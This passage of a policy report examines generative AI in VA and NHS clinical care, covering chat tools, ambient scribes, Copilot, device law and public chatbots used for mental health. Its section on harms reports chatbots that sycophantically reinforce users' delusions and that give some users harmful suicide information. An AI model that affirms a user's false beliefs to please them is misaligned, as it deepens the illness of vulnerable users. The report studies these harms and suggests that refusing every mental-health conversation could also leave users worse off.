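In 2025 the safety centre asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. That category would help only with incidents where someone already suspects AI. To find the others, the VA would need to mark AI-assisted notes when clinicians save them, so that investigators could compare error rates between these and other notes.

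### The scribe that the VA does treat as high-impact

The VA already applies stricter rules to its Ambient AI Scribe, which does much the same job. The scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The VA classes it as high-impact, so the department must follow the federal minimum practices for it.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The conversation itself | Whatever the clinician pastes in |
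| Output | A draft note | A draft note, a summary or almost anything else |
| High-impact | Yes | No |
| Testing before clinical use | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring for harm | Required | No process specific to AI at the time of the review |
| Known use | About 4,000 staff in mid-2026 | More than 95,000 users of VA GPT, clinical share unknown |

The figure of 4,000 comes from GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. According to ClearanceJobs, the scribe is used only with the veteran's consent, and a clinician reviews and edits each draft before it enters the record.

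The VA also bought the scribe more cautiously. Charles Worthington, then its chief technology officer, told Congress that the department was running structured pilots to decide what to buy (GovCIO Media, *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*). By September 2026 the VA was ready to expand use gradually, according to Robles's *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (2026). A contract with several suppliers now lets medical centres and regional networks place orders worth up to $775.7 million in total over five years.

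The scribe may be slow to reach mental health clinics. Charon announced in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence (AI) scribe assistance to roll out in Primary Care* that the VA in Providence would start with primary care in March 2026, and VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System describes the same starting point in *Transforming care through conversation VA’s Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026). One supplier, Abridge, has piloted its product at more than 75 VA medical centres. In *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, Pennic (2026) lists the settings as primary care, twelve medical and surgical specialties and the VA's virtual care networks, and does not name mental health. A VA psychologist who wants help with notes may therefore have only the chatbot, which is less closely monitored.

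The VA has to look for errors made by the scribe, but not for those made by the general-purpose chat tools. The inspectors did not measure the scribe's accuracy, so they did not show that its drafts are safer.

### Is a chatbot like a search engine?

VA leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were comparable to search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. Hospitals are not normally expected to run an impact assessment before a doctor uses a search engine. After the January memorandum, the VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says*.

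Federal policy also partly supported VA leaders, who said they had put rapid access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation.

The benefits may be considerable. The department's AI strategy, VA (2025), reports that the VA GPT pilot saved each user about 10 hours a month and cost $1.25 per user per month. Users' estimates in the inventory, two to three hours a week, are similar. Kimberly McManus, the acting chief AI officer, argued in September 2026 that "there is risk of not deploying technology", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. One such risk is that clinicians without an approved chatbot would paste patient details into a public one. But the figures on time saved cover all kinds of office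 work and do not show that clinical notes take less time once a clinician has checked them properly.

The inspectors called the search-engine comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas the chatbots combine and transform their input into new text, such as a record entry based on a transcript. The comparison was particularly weak during the review, when neither chatbot could search the web. The inspectors also noted that the same White House memorandum requires agencies to manage risk in proportion to the anticipated harm. The VA had warned in its own 2023 bulletin that generative AI brings "new risks and unknown consequences".

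AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. A draft note arguably isn't one, because a note often records decisions that a clinician has already made. This is a better argument for the VA than the comparison with a search engine, but it applies equally to the scribe, which the VA does class as high-impact. It is also much less convincing for the 17 prompts that summarise patient care. A psychologist can check a draft note against their memory of the session, but someone who reads a summary in place of a long record has nothing to check it against, and may well base a decision on it.

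Federal policy allowed the VA to make this case openly by documenting why the chatbots were not high-impact. The inventory has a category for such exemptions, but the VA put none of its entries there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The VA seems to have classified the chatbots by their official description as office tools rather than by how clinicians use them. Yet it classified its public VA.gov chatbot as high-impact.

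The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for the review. Colleagues had reviewed the prompts, and the inspectors checked the output against the originals. They concluded that their use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for any decision. The same product can therefore carry different risks depending on how an office uses it. Reviewing prompts and checking output against the source are safeguards that the VA could also introduce for clinical notes at little cost.

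### Three recommendations, due in April 2027

The inspectors addressed three recommendations to the head of the VHA, the under secretary for health:

1. Review how staff use the chatbots, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chatbots.
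3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related incidents.

The under secretary, John Bartrum, agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for each. A VHA working group will write guidance on clinical use. According to Bartrum's response, the guidance will cover performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, continued monitoring, training and transparency. This list is close to the minimum practices, but the response does not mention appeals or feedback from patients. It also does not commit the VA to classing the chatbots as high-impact, although the second recommendation does not strictly require that.

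The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. These could work against the third recommendation, because clinicians who fear a penalty may not report a chatbot's role in an error. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI incidents, and the VA would probably learn more from that approach.

Soon after the January memorandum, the VA gave the patient safety centre a place on the committee that assesses AI for the VHA. The centre has supplied safety information for the launch of new generative AI products. It also plans to work with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category in the reporting system and to check whether AI played a role when it investigates the causes of serious incidents. The inspectors described no plan to label AI-written notes, though the promised "transparency mechanisms"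 could include labels.

In July 2026 the summary page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* still listed all three recommendations as open, which is unsurprising so long before the deadline. Bartrum resigned that month, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*, and Worthington has also left. The working group can continue without them, but neither will be accountable if the deadline is missed.

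Clinicians can keep using both chatbots in the meantime, and McManus said in September that the VA would soon introduce more AI tools. She co-wrote a 2023 VA paper that the inspectors cite on the need for "clear guidance and guardrails". If the VA meets its target, it will issue guidance for clinical use almost four years after that paper.

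## Note-taking tools and Copilot in the NHS

The NHS also gives its staff general-purpose models, but with narrower stated uses than the VA's chat tools. One such product is the ambient scribe, often called ambient voice technology in the NHS, which does the same job as the VA's scribe. Another is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. NHS England expects a trust to write a safety case for a scribe, but it treats Copilot as office software that staff must not use in clinical decisions. Nearly all its guidance covers health and care in general, not mental health alone.

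### From the recording to the signed note

Suppose a psychologist uses a scribe for an assessment in a community mental health team.

1. The psychologist explains what the product will record, what it will produce and who will use the result, and gives the patient a chance to object.
2. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. Some products label each speaker.
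3. A large language model condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. It may also draft a letter to the GP or suggest clinical codes.
4. The psychologist corrects the draft and approves it.
5. The product files the note in the patient's electronic record.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (version 3, 29 July 2026) requires these products to connect directly to the record system. The connection prevents notes from ending up in the wrong patient's record and removes the copying and pasting that the VA's chat tools depend on.

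The model can leave out more from a long session. An hour of therapy might contain 500 sentences. At the omission rate that Asgari and colleagues found, the draft would leave out clinical information from about 17 of them.

In *Beyond the hype*, Accurx, which sells a scribe, acknowledges other difficulties. Mental health appointments are full of subtext and meaningful silence, and clinicians can tire of correcting wordy notes with little clinical content. The company suggests that clinicians give the scribe some context before the appointment and a summary afterwards. This seems sensible for a suicide risk assessment, because the psychologist would dictate the conclusion instead of leaving the model to infer it.

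Risk statements need exact wording. NHS England warns that a scribe can mistake a hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. If a patient says, "If I ever got as low as my brother did, I'd probably do the same," a colleague needs to know, even though the patient has not reported a current plan. A draft could wrongly record a plan or leave the remark out.

Recordings also contain details a psychologist would not normally write down, such as the name of an abusive relative. The trust therefore has to decide how long the supplier keeps audio and transcripts, and who responds when a patient asks for copies.

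Staff do not need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in that patient's own care, though the patient can object, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). NHS England instead requires openness about the recording. Some trusts go further, such as Midlands Partnership, which planned to seek and record consent each time in a summer 2026 pilot that included mental health staff, according to HTN's *Ambient voice pilot launches at Midlands Partnership University* (2026). NHS England also wants trusts to check whether scribes make any group of patients reluctant to seek care. In mental health, that could include people who fear surveillance.

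### Unapproved scribes and the 2025 warning

Some clinicians started using scribes before their organisations had checked them. On 9 June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, warned in a letter that products that broke NHS rules were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. He told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. The warning gave no figure and covered all clinical care, so it does not show how common the practice was in mental health.

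NHS England at the time required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least class I medical device status and to undergo a safety assessment and a data protection assessment before use, according to SSLMCs, which represents GPs. The British Medical Association reminded GPs that practices are ultimately responsible for the consequences of using these products (Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools*).

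NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* now requires staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it. This puts some of the work on individuals, but a clinician can ask the trust's digital team, which is much easier than judging a supplier's claims about device status.

### The registry and the trust's own checks

NHS England's longer-term response was a public list of suppliers. It had 19 names at its launch in January 2026, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026), and 30 by 8 October, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* sets out what a supplier must submit:

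- a current DTAC assessment and the certificates that go with it
- evidence of benefit in the NHS setting where it wants to sell, which can be a case study or a report
- proof that the product can connect to NHS systems
- a video showing that the product does what the application claims
- an account of how the supplier monitors and reports performance
- prices

NHS England checks only that each supplier's submission is complete. It does not endorse the suppliers, and the published notice sets no minimum accuracy. The registry saves buyers from collecting the same documents 30 times, but a listing is not evidence that a scribe writes accurate notes. A mental health trust should also ask whether the evidence of benefit comes from mental health care or from another specialty, such as orthopaedics.

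The trust has to do the rest, starting with the usual safety cases and a data protection assessment. It also trains staff, including on where to put the microphone. Before starting a pilot or commercial talks, it should get assurance from its integrated care board and regional team.

A pilot can last up to four months and does not exempt the supplier from any requirement. This is stricter than the White House rules for the VA, which exempt limited pilots from the minimum practices.

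After launch, the trust should audit notes, review incident reports and track the system's performance. It must collect and analyse its own data rather than rely on the manufacturer's. NHS England asks trusts to focus particularly on people with regional accents, speech disorders or English as a second language, since speech recognition may work less well for them. Staff report safety concerns through the national incident reporting service, and to the MHRA as well if the scribe is a medical device.

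NHS England does not specify how many notes to audit, and its example templates for the safety documents were still in development in July 2026. The number matters. Suppose one note in 200 contains a dangerous error about risk. The chance that an audit of 50 notes finds none is:

(1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The trust would need to check about 600 notes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors also need the recording or transcript, because the note alone doesn't show what was left out. They can't do this check if the trust deletes recordings quickly to protect patients' privacy.

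The model behind a scribe can change during the contract. In a joint letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the heads of digital at NHS England and of the MHRA told boards to secure contractual rights to audit compliance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the model.

### When a scribe becomes a medical device

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, works through nine examples. A scribe that only records, condenses or organises what people said is not a medical device. It becomes one if the manufacturer intends it to help with diagnosis or treatment, or to act on its own conclusions.

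Suppose a patient tells the psychologist, "I'm not sleeping, I've stopped seeing friends, and some nights I count out my tablets." The table shows how the MHRA's reasoning applies to what a scribe might do next.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the sentence | No |
| Summarises it as "poor sleep, social withdrawal, counts tablets at night" | No |
| Puts "counts tablets" under the "risk" heading of a form, for the psychologist to confirm | No |
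| Suggests the code for depression because the psychologist said "depression" | No |
| Suggests depression as a diagnosis when nobody mentioned it | Yes |
| Rates the patient as at high risk of suicide | Almost certainly, though the MHRA gives no such example |
| Decides that a test is necessary and orders it without asking the psychologist | Yes |

A device that suggests diagnoses is in class IIa if it supplies decisive information, such as a probability of depression that clinicians rely on when choosing treatment. Otherwise it is usually in class I.

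The suicide rating is harder to classify because the MHRA's example of decisive information is the probability of "a disease or condition", and suicide risk is not obviously either. A supplier could argue that its rating belongs in class I, where no outside body would examine it, even though it is one of the most consequential things a mental health scribe could produce.

A plain summariser also becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A product with a button that generates possible diagnoses is a device even if it carries a disclaimer. But an unintended output, such as a diagnosis the model invents, does not by itself make the product a device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse, and NHS England requires safeguards that keep a scribe within its stated use. Both matter when a scribe lets clinicians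 type their own instructions, because a psychologist could ask it for the likely diagnosis.

In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's ruling, while BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates. The Royal College of Physicians' main objection, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, is that summarising involves judgement, because the model selects what is important enough to include. The college also expects clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility for errors, and similar products to face different rules because companies market them differently.

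The objection about summaries is persuasive, because a draft that leaves out the tablets could mislead a colleague as badly as a wrong risk rating could. But classing the tools as medical devices would not have led to an independent test of the summaries, since manufacturers certify class I products themselves. Device status matters more after launch, because the MHRA's deadlines for reporting serious incidents cover only devices. The NHS still requires safety cases, but Oskrochi and colleagues found that most digital tools lacked them.

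The ruling also left NHS England's documents inconsistent. The registry notice of 29 July still requires class I status from every supplier, while the guidance of the same date requires registration with the MHRA only "as applicable".

### What the NHS pilots measured

One of the few pilots in a mental health service took place at CNWL (2025), a London trust. Ten clinicians in its child and adolescent service used a scribe called Anathem between July and October 2024. The trust reports preliminary evidence of less administrative work. The 20% increase in capacity cited alongside the pilot is the supplier's claim.

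Seeing 20% more patients in the same hours is a demanding target. If an assessment takes 60 minutes and writing it up takes another 30, a clinician has to cut the total from 90 minutes to 75, so the scribe must save half the writing time after allowing for corrections. Testing the scribe with ten clinicians over four months could show whether this is plausible.

Larger pilots took place outside mental health services. Oxford University Hospitals tested four products, Accurx Scribe, Tortus, Heidi and Lyrebird, with inpatients and outpatients. Almost 90% of clinicians reported spending less time on documentation, and 99.7% of patients consented, according to HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026). The time savings are self-reported, not measured. The consent rate is encouraging, but patients in a general hospital have less reason to worry about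 being recorded than someone describing abuse or paranoid thoughts.

At Hertfordshire Community NHS Trust, 150 clinicians used Accurx's scribe for more than 13,000 consultations in six months, an average of about 87 each, or three to four a week. The trust then signed a three-year contract for more than 1,000 clinicians. The pilot figures don't measure whether the notes were accurate or whether the scribe saved time.

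A rapid evaluation of scribes in the NHS may add better data. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) introduced the evaluation's first findings in February and described plans for a second phase. It mentions adoption in primary care, outpatient clinics and emergency departments. NHS England's national support for scribes will start with outpatient clinics, so good evidence from therapy sessions may take longer.

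In a six-week pilot with 40 clinicians, Midlands Partnership asked patients about their feelings and concerns. For the results to be useful for mental health, the trust would have to report them separately for mental health services and include the patients who declined.

### Copilot for half a million staff

Copilot is reaching far more staff than any AI scribe. In June 2026 NHS England announced that 505,000 clinicians and support staff would get it, with the rollout due by October. NHS England expects clinicians and medical secretaries to draft letters with Copilot, and ward clerks to use it for discharges and bed management (*500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*).

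NHS England justified the rollout with a trial in which more than 30,000 staff at 90 organisations had access to Copilot. It reported a saving of 43 minutes a day per person, or five weeks a year. The savings were self-reported, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025). Five weeks also assumes that people work all 260 weekdays of the year, with no holidays:

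43 minutes × 260 ≈ 186 hours, or five weeks of 37.5 hours

Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* makes the basis for the 43 minutes look weaker still. It draws on a freedom of information request that the magazine Private Eye reported. The figure came from 86 case studies that participating organisations had submitted. The same evaluation also included a lower figure, four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day. The tax authority HMRC found a similar saving, about an hour a week, in a trial that Office Watch describes as randomised. The consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot installations, wrote the NHS evaluation. Accenture also processes data for the service under NHS England's acceptable use policy for Copilot.

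NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance*, last edited in May 2026, says staff must not use Copilot to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, choose a patient's care pathway or interpret health data. Copilot should not have access to patient record or triage systems. It can support clinical administration, and NHS England has a safety case and hazard log for it. The VA, by contrast, allowed clinical use of its chat tools without defining which uses were acceptable.

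The data rules are more detailed. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance for information governance professionals* recommends a data protection impact assessment and provides a template. Trusts should tell patients about Copilot in their privacy notices, delete records they no longer need and regularly audit who can see what.

Those audits matter because Copilot can search any email or document the user has permission to open, including ones the user does not know about. A letter describing a patient's history of sexual abuse, saved in a folder with loose permissions, could turn up in a colleague's search results. On the shared NHS.net system, staff at other organisations could also find it if someone had made it public.

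Each organisation has to work out what counts as "clinical administration". A psychologist who asks Copilot to shorten a discharge letter is doing administration. Asking it to read a year of letters and list every mention of self-harm before an appointment looks similar, but the answer could affect treatment. NHS England tells organisations to monitor how staff use Copilot and warns that they can use it beyond its intended purpose. It suggests regular reviews of use and outputs, but lets each organisation decide how and how often to do them.

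According to NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, Microsoft has made the free version, Copilot Chat, available to every NHS.net user, and it draws on the web but cannot open a user's files by itself. A clinician could still paste in a patient's notes, as VA staff do. The May guidance includes Copilot Chat in its definition of Copilot but then states that the guidance relates to the paid version, so a trust should make clear in its own policy that the ban on clinical decisions covers both versions.

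Copilot can also summarise meetings. If a therapist used it to write up a video appointment, they would be using it as an AI scribe, and the trust would need a safety case for that use. According to NHS England's scribe guidance, AI add-ons to existing software can be scribes too. Microsoft's Dragon product is on the supplier registry, but Copilot is not.

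## Public chatbots that patients use without NHS or VA approval

Patients can also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT on their own phones, and neither the NHS nor the VA controls whether they do. Nobody completes a DTAC form or writes a safety case before a patient tells the chatbot about a panic attack, and often no clinician learns of the conversation.

### How many people use them

The most quoted British figure comes from Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. The charity commissioned the polling company Censuswide to survey 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over between 27 October and 3 November 2025, and 37% said they had used an AI chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support their mental health or wellbeing. Among those users, 66% had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, and 29% had used a specialised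 one such as Wysa. About a quarter of all respondents had therefore used a general-purpose chatbot in this way.

"Mental health or wellbeing" is broad enough to cover both someone who asks for tips on sleeping better and someone who describes suicidal thoughts. People give more cautious answers to narrower questions. *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health. In Mental Health UK's poll, 37% ruled out using AI for support in future.

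Young adults use chatbots most. Mental Health UK found that 64% of people aged 25 to 34 had used them, compared with 15% of those aged 55 and over. BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, a July 2026 survey by the counsellors' professional body, found that 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a person about their mental health, and a fifth had used it instead of a therapist.

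American estimates vary just as much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects studies that put use among adults at 24% to 47%, while a survey of 428 students in early 2024 found only 5%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a lower figure than most of these, even though adults under 30 use chatbots heavily.

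The best available figure for American veterans is much lower still. Ipsos' *Veterans’ Opinions on Mental Health Care* (2025) asked 525 veterans in August 2025 how likely they were to use various "new forms of mental health care". Fewer than 0.5% (at most two or three people) already used AI chatbots. Another 10% said they were somewhat or very likely to use them, and 74% said they were not at all likely to.

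Ipsos drew a random sample from a nationally representative panel, so its method is sound. But the survey's wording probably lowered the figure, because a veteran who tells ChatGPT about nightmares may not think of that as mental health care. Keita Franklin, a former senior adviser on suicide prevention at the VA, says in *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026) that veterans already turn to AI tools for support. One in five veterans in the Ipsos survey had worried that seeking care would harm their career or lead others to judge them, and a chatbot seems to avoid both risks.

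### Three products under British device law

Under the MHRA's guidance on digital mental health technology, products that people use for the same need can be regulated differently. As with the referral chatbots, the outcome depends on whether the intended purpose is medical and on what the software does with information. The table applies the guidance step by step to three invented or familiar products that use generative AI.

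| Step | App that offers therapy for depression | App for everyday stress | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | To treat depression through conversation | To help people without a mental health condition to relax | To answer almost any request |
| Clinical task | Yes, treatment | Possibly | Only when a user asks for one |
| Clinical condition | Yes | No | None in the stated purpose |
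| Functionality | High | High | High |
| Medical device? | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Class in Great Britain | Probably I | None | None |

The therapy app is the simplest case because the MHRA gives "AI therapist" as an example of a treatment. The British rule for treatment devices covers products that deliver energy to the body, such as electrical stimulators, so it does not cover an app that only holds conversations. Unless another rule applies, the app falls into class I and its maker certifies it without an outside examiner. It could move up to class IIa if it told users which condition they might have, because even a tentative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis" when the user is not a clinician.

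The stress app falls outside medical device law only while everything about it fits its stated purpose. The MHRA would infer a medical purpose if an NHS service recommended the app, or if the app included the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and let people keep using it whatever their score. The company could direct people with high scores to other help. It could instead drop the questionnaire, which would be cheaper, but then it would not know how ill its users are.

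ChatGPT can act as a therapist or symptom checker on request, so its functionality is not low, but it falls outside medical device law because OpenAI does not offer it for treating mental illness. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Military.com that none of the widely used chatbots claim to provide mental health support. A therapy app offered for treating depression would be a medical device even if it ran on the same AI model as ChatGPT and a patient typed the same words into both.

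The guidance leaves some room for argument, because in one example the MHRA tells the maker of a well-being app that GPs recommend for depression to treat it as a medical device or make sure nobody uses it for a medical purpose. OpenAI would face a hard choice if this were applied strictly to ChatGPT, since about two-thirds of British users have asked it about their health and wellbeing, according to Gifford. But the example concerns a dedicated app, and none of the MHRA's worked examples is a general-purpose chatbot.

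In January 2026 an MP asked whether AI had adequate safeguards for mental health queries. The health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026), in *Mental Health*, replied that public applications outside the NHS, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, "are not regulated as medical technologies" and may give harmful information. He strongly advised people to be careful and pointed them to the NHS website or a health professional. His answer is clear about those two products but misleading as a general rule, because whether an app is legally a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A therapy app can therefore be a medical device even if the NHS never uses it.

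### Whether actual use should decide

The 2026 policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* calls for urgent regulation because people already use these products for care. It cites a survey across ten countries and regions in which about 54% of consumers had used AI tools for emotional or mental well-being. In Britain, Centre for Mental Health's 25 November 2026 briefing, *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, asks the government to regulate general-purpose AI with safety standards, transparency requirements and public guidance on the risks.

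The main argument for judging a product by its use is that harm depends on what people do with it. The present test, which relies on what the maker says the product is for, also gives companies a reason to be vague. A small company that says its chatbot helps with depression must produce clinical evidence and report serious incidents to the MHRA within days, while a much larger company with many more depressed users has neither duty if it makes no such claim.

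OpenAI knows that people with mental health problems use ChatGPT. In October 2025 it reported that more than a million users a week showed "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Communicating about AI Chatbots and Mental Health*.

There are good arguments against classing chatbots as medical devices based purely on how people use them. Under device law, assessors test a product against its maker's claims. If the maker claims nothing, they have no patient group to study, no benefit to measure and no obvious treatment to compare it with. People also take their symptoms to search engines and online forums, so a test based purely on use could make those medical devices too.

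A company might also respond by blocking every conversation about mental health. In Mental Health UK's poll, 20% of users said that a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. This is self-reported, but at least some of them would probably have been worse off if the chatbot had refused to talk to them.

If regulators inferred a chatbot's purpose from its behaviour, they could also discourage companies from adding safeguards. In the MHRA's examples, software performs a clinical task when it "detects" or "flags" a problem, so a feature that recognises suicidal messages could count as evidence that the whole chatbot is a medical device.

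These objections are arguments against classifying ChatGPT as a medical device. They are weaker arguments against giving its maker specific duties for a use it knows about, such as meeting a standard for replies to suicidal users, publishing test results and reporting deaths. The Centre for Mental Health's proposals would allow such rules without requiring anyone to decide what ChatGPT is for.

### The Therabot trial

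Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a generative chatbot, to provide therapy. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the Therabot study the first clinical trial of such a product. People who argue that AI can treat patients often cite the study's results first.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put 104 on a waiting list, according to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research. The first group received a daily prompt to use Therabot for four weeks, then could continue without prompts for another four.

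Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, for all three conditions and at four and eight weeks. In the Therabot group, 95% of participants used the chatbot, sending 260 messages on average and spending about six hours on it. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

A waiting-list comparison shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but it does not show that Therabot was as good as a therapist or even a self-help course. Waiting-list comparisons of the online therapy courses that NICE assessed have the same limitation.

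Staff also supervised the chatbot. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The corrections were few for roughly 26,000 messages from participants, but there was about one safety intervention for every seven of the 106 participants. At that rate, a service with a million similar users would need about 140,000 interventions in the same period.

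The result does not carry over to ChatGPT or any other general-purpose model, for several reasons:

- **Training.** The developers used dialogues between therapists and patients that experts had prepared, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Heinz and colleagues wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).
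- **Users.** The researchers screened everyone who took part. Anyone can open a public chatbot, including a person in the middle of a psychotic episode.
- **Supervision.** Participants had a research team that could step in. Someone using ChatGPT alone at night does not.
- **Routine.** Daily prompts kept people coming back for treatment, whereas someone using a public chatbot may ask one question and leave, or talk to it for hours every day.

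None of this shows that a general-purpose model would do worse. The leading models have improved greatly since the trial, and one might outperform Therabot. Its maker would need to test it in a separate trial, preferably against an established treatment.

### Twenty-two kinds of harm and no reliable rates

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 articles from five databases. It identified 22 types of risk or harm, including false information, breaches of privacy, emotional dependence and the sudden loss of a chatbot when its maker shuts it down. The list comes only from the 32 articles that discuss harms in general terms without new data, so it reflects researchers' concerns rather than measured harms.

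The other 87 articles cover narrower topics, and most contain data.

| Topic | Articles | Main evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion | How often any of them happens |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests with invented prompts | How bad replies affect real users |
| Overreliance on AI for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments | Long-term effects |
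| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time | Whether chatbots cause the distress |
| "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use) | 7 | Six theoretical articles and one test | Whether chatbots cause or worsen delusions |

Articles on how chatbots might reinforce delusions offer a plausible theory but describe few patients. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. Someone who suspects that the neighbours are spying on them may get a sympathetic reply, take it as confirmation and return with a firmer belief. The chatbot then adapts to that belief, which may strengthen it further. In the one test that Diel and colleagues found, chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated user only hinted at than ones stated openly.

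Poor mental health may partly cause emotional dependence on chatbots, not just result from it. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the chatbot use that researchers assigned had no significant effect, while participants who chose to use chatbots more had worse outcomes. Distressed people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Chatbots could still harm them, but a correlation between heavy use and poor mental health does not show this.

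In Mental Health UK's poll, 11% of users said that a chatbot had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. If all 740 or so users answered, 9% is about 67 people.

These answers are worrying, but they do not measure how often chatbots cause harm. Some of the 67 may have been suicidal before they opened the chatbot, and a poll cannot show what would have happened without it. In the same poll, 21% said that a chatbot had given them useful information about managing suicidal thoughts. The only survey of this kind in Diel and colleagues' review suggested that harmful content was uncommon among regular users.

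*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of patients' records that found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. These cases show that clinicians are seeing the problem, but not how common it is, because a record mentions a chatbot only if the patient brought it up and the clinician wrote it down.

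Diel and colleagues excluded studies of benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They included preprints and did not assess the studies' quality.

### What tests of public chatbots measure

Researchers can test how a chatbot replies to a suicidal message more easily than they can measure what happens to the person afterwards. They write a prompt, collect the reply and ask clinicians to score it. Across such studies, Diel and colleagues found that chatbots usually give adequate safety information when someone asks about suicide. But chatbots sometimes rate a case as more or less serious than clinicians do, and quality varies widely between products. Franklin told Military.com that some tools do not reliably direct people to 988, the American suicide and crisis line.

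*How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, a blog post by a therapist who writes as epachesky, describes a 2026 comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most likely to give potentially harmful replies and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least. The post also reports results from MindEval, a 2025 framework that scores chatbots out of 5 on mental health conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 3.83, and a small Qwen model had the lowest, 2.16. These averages don't measure how often a model fails a suicidal user. Rankings of particular models also date quickly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer ones.

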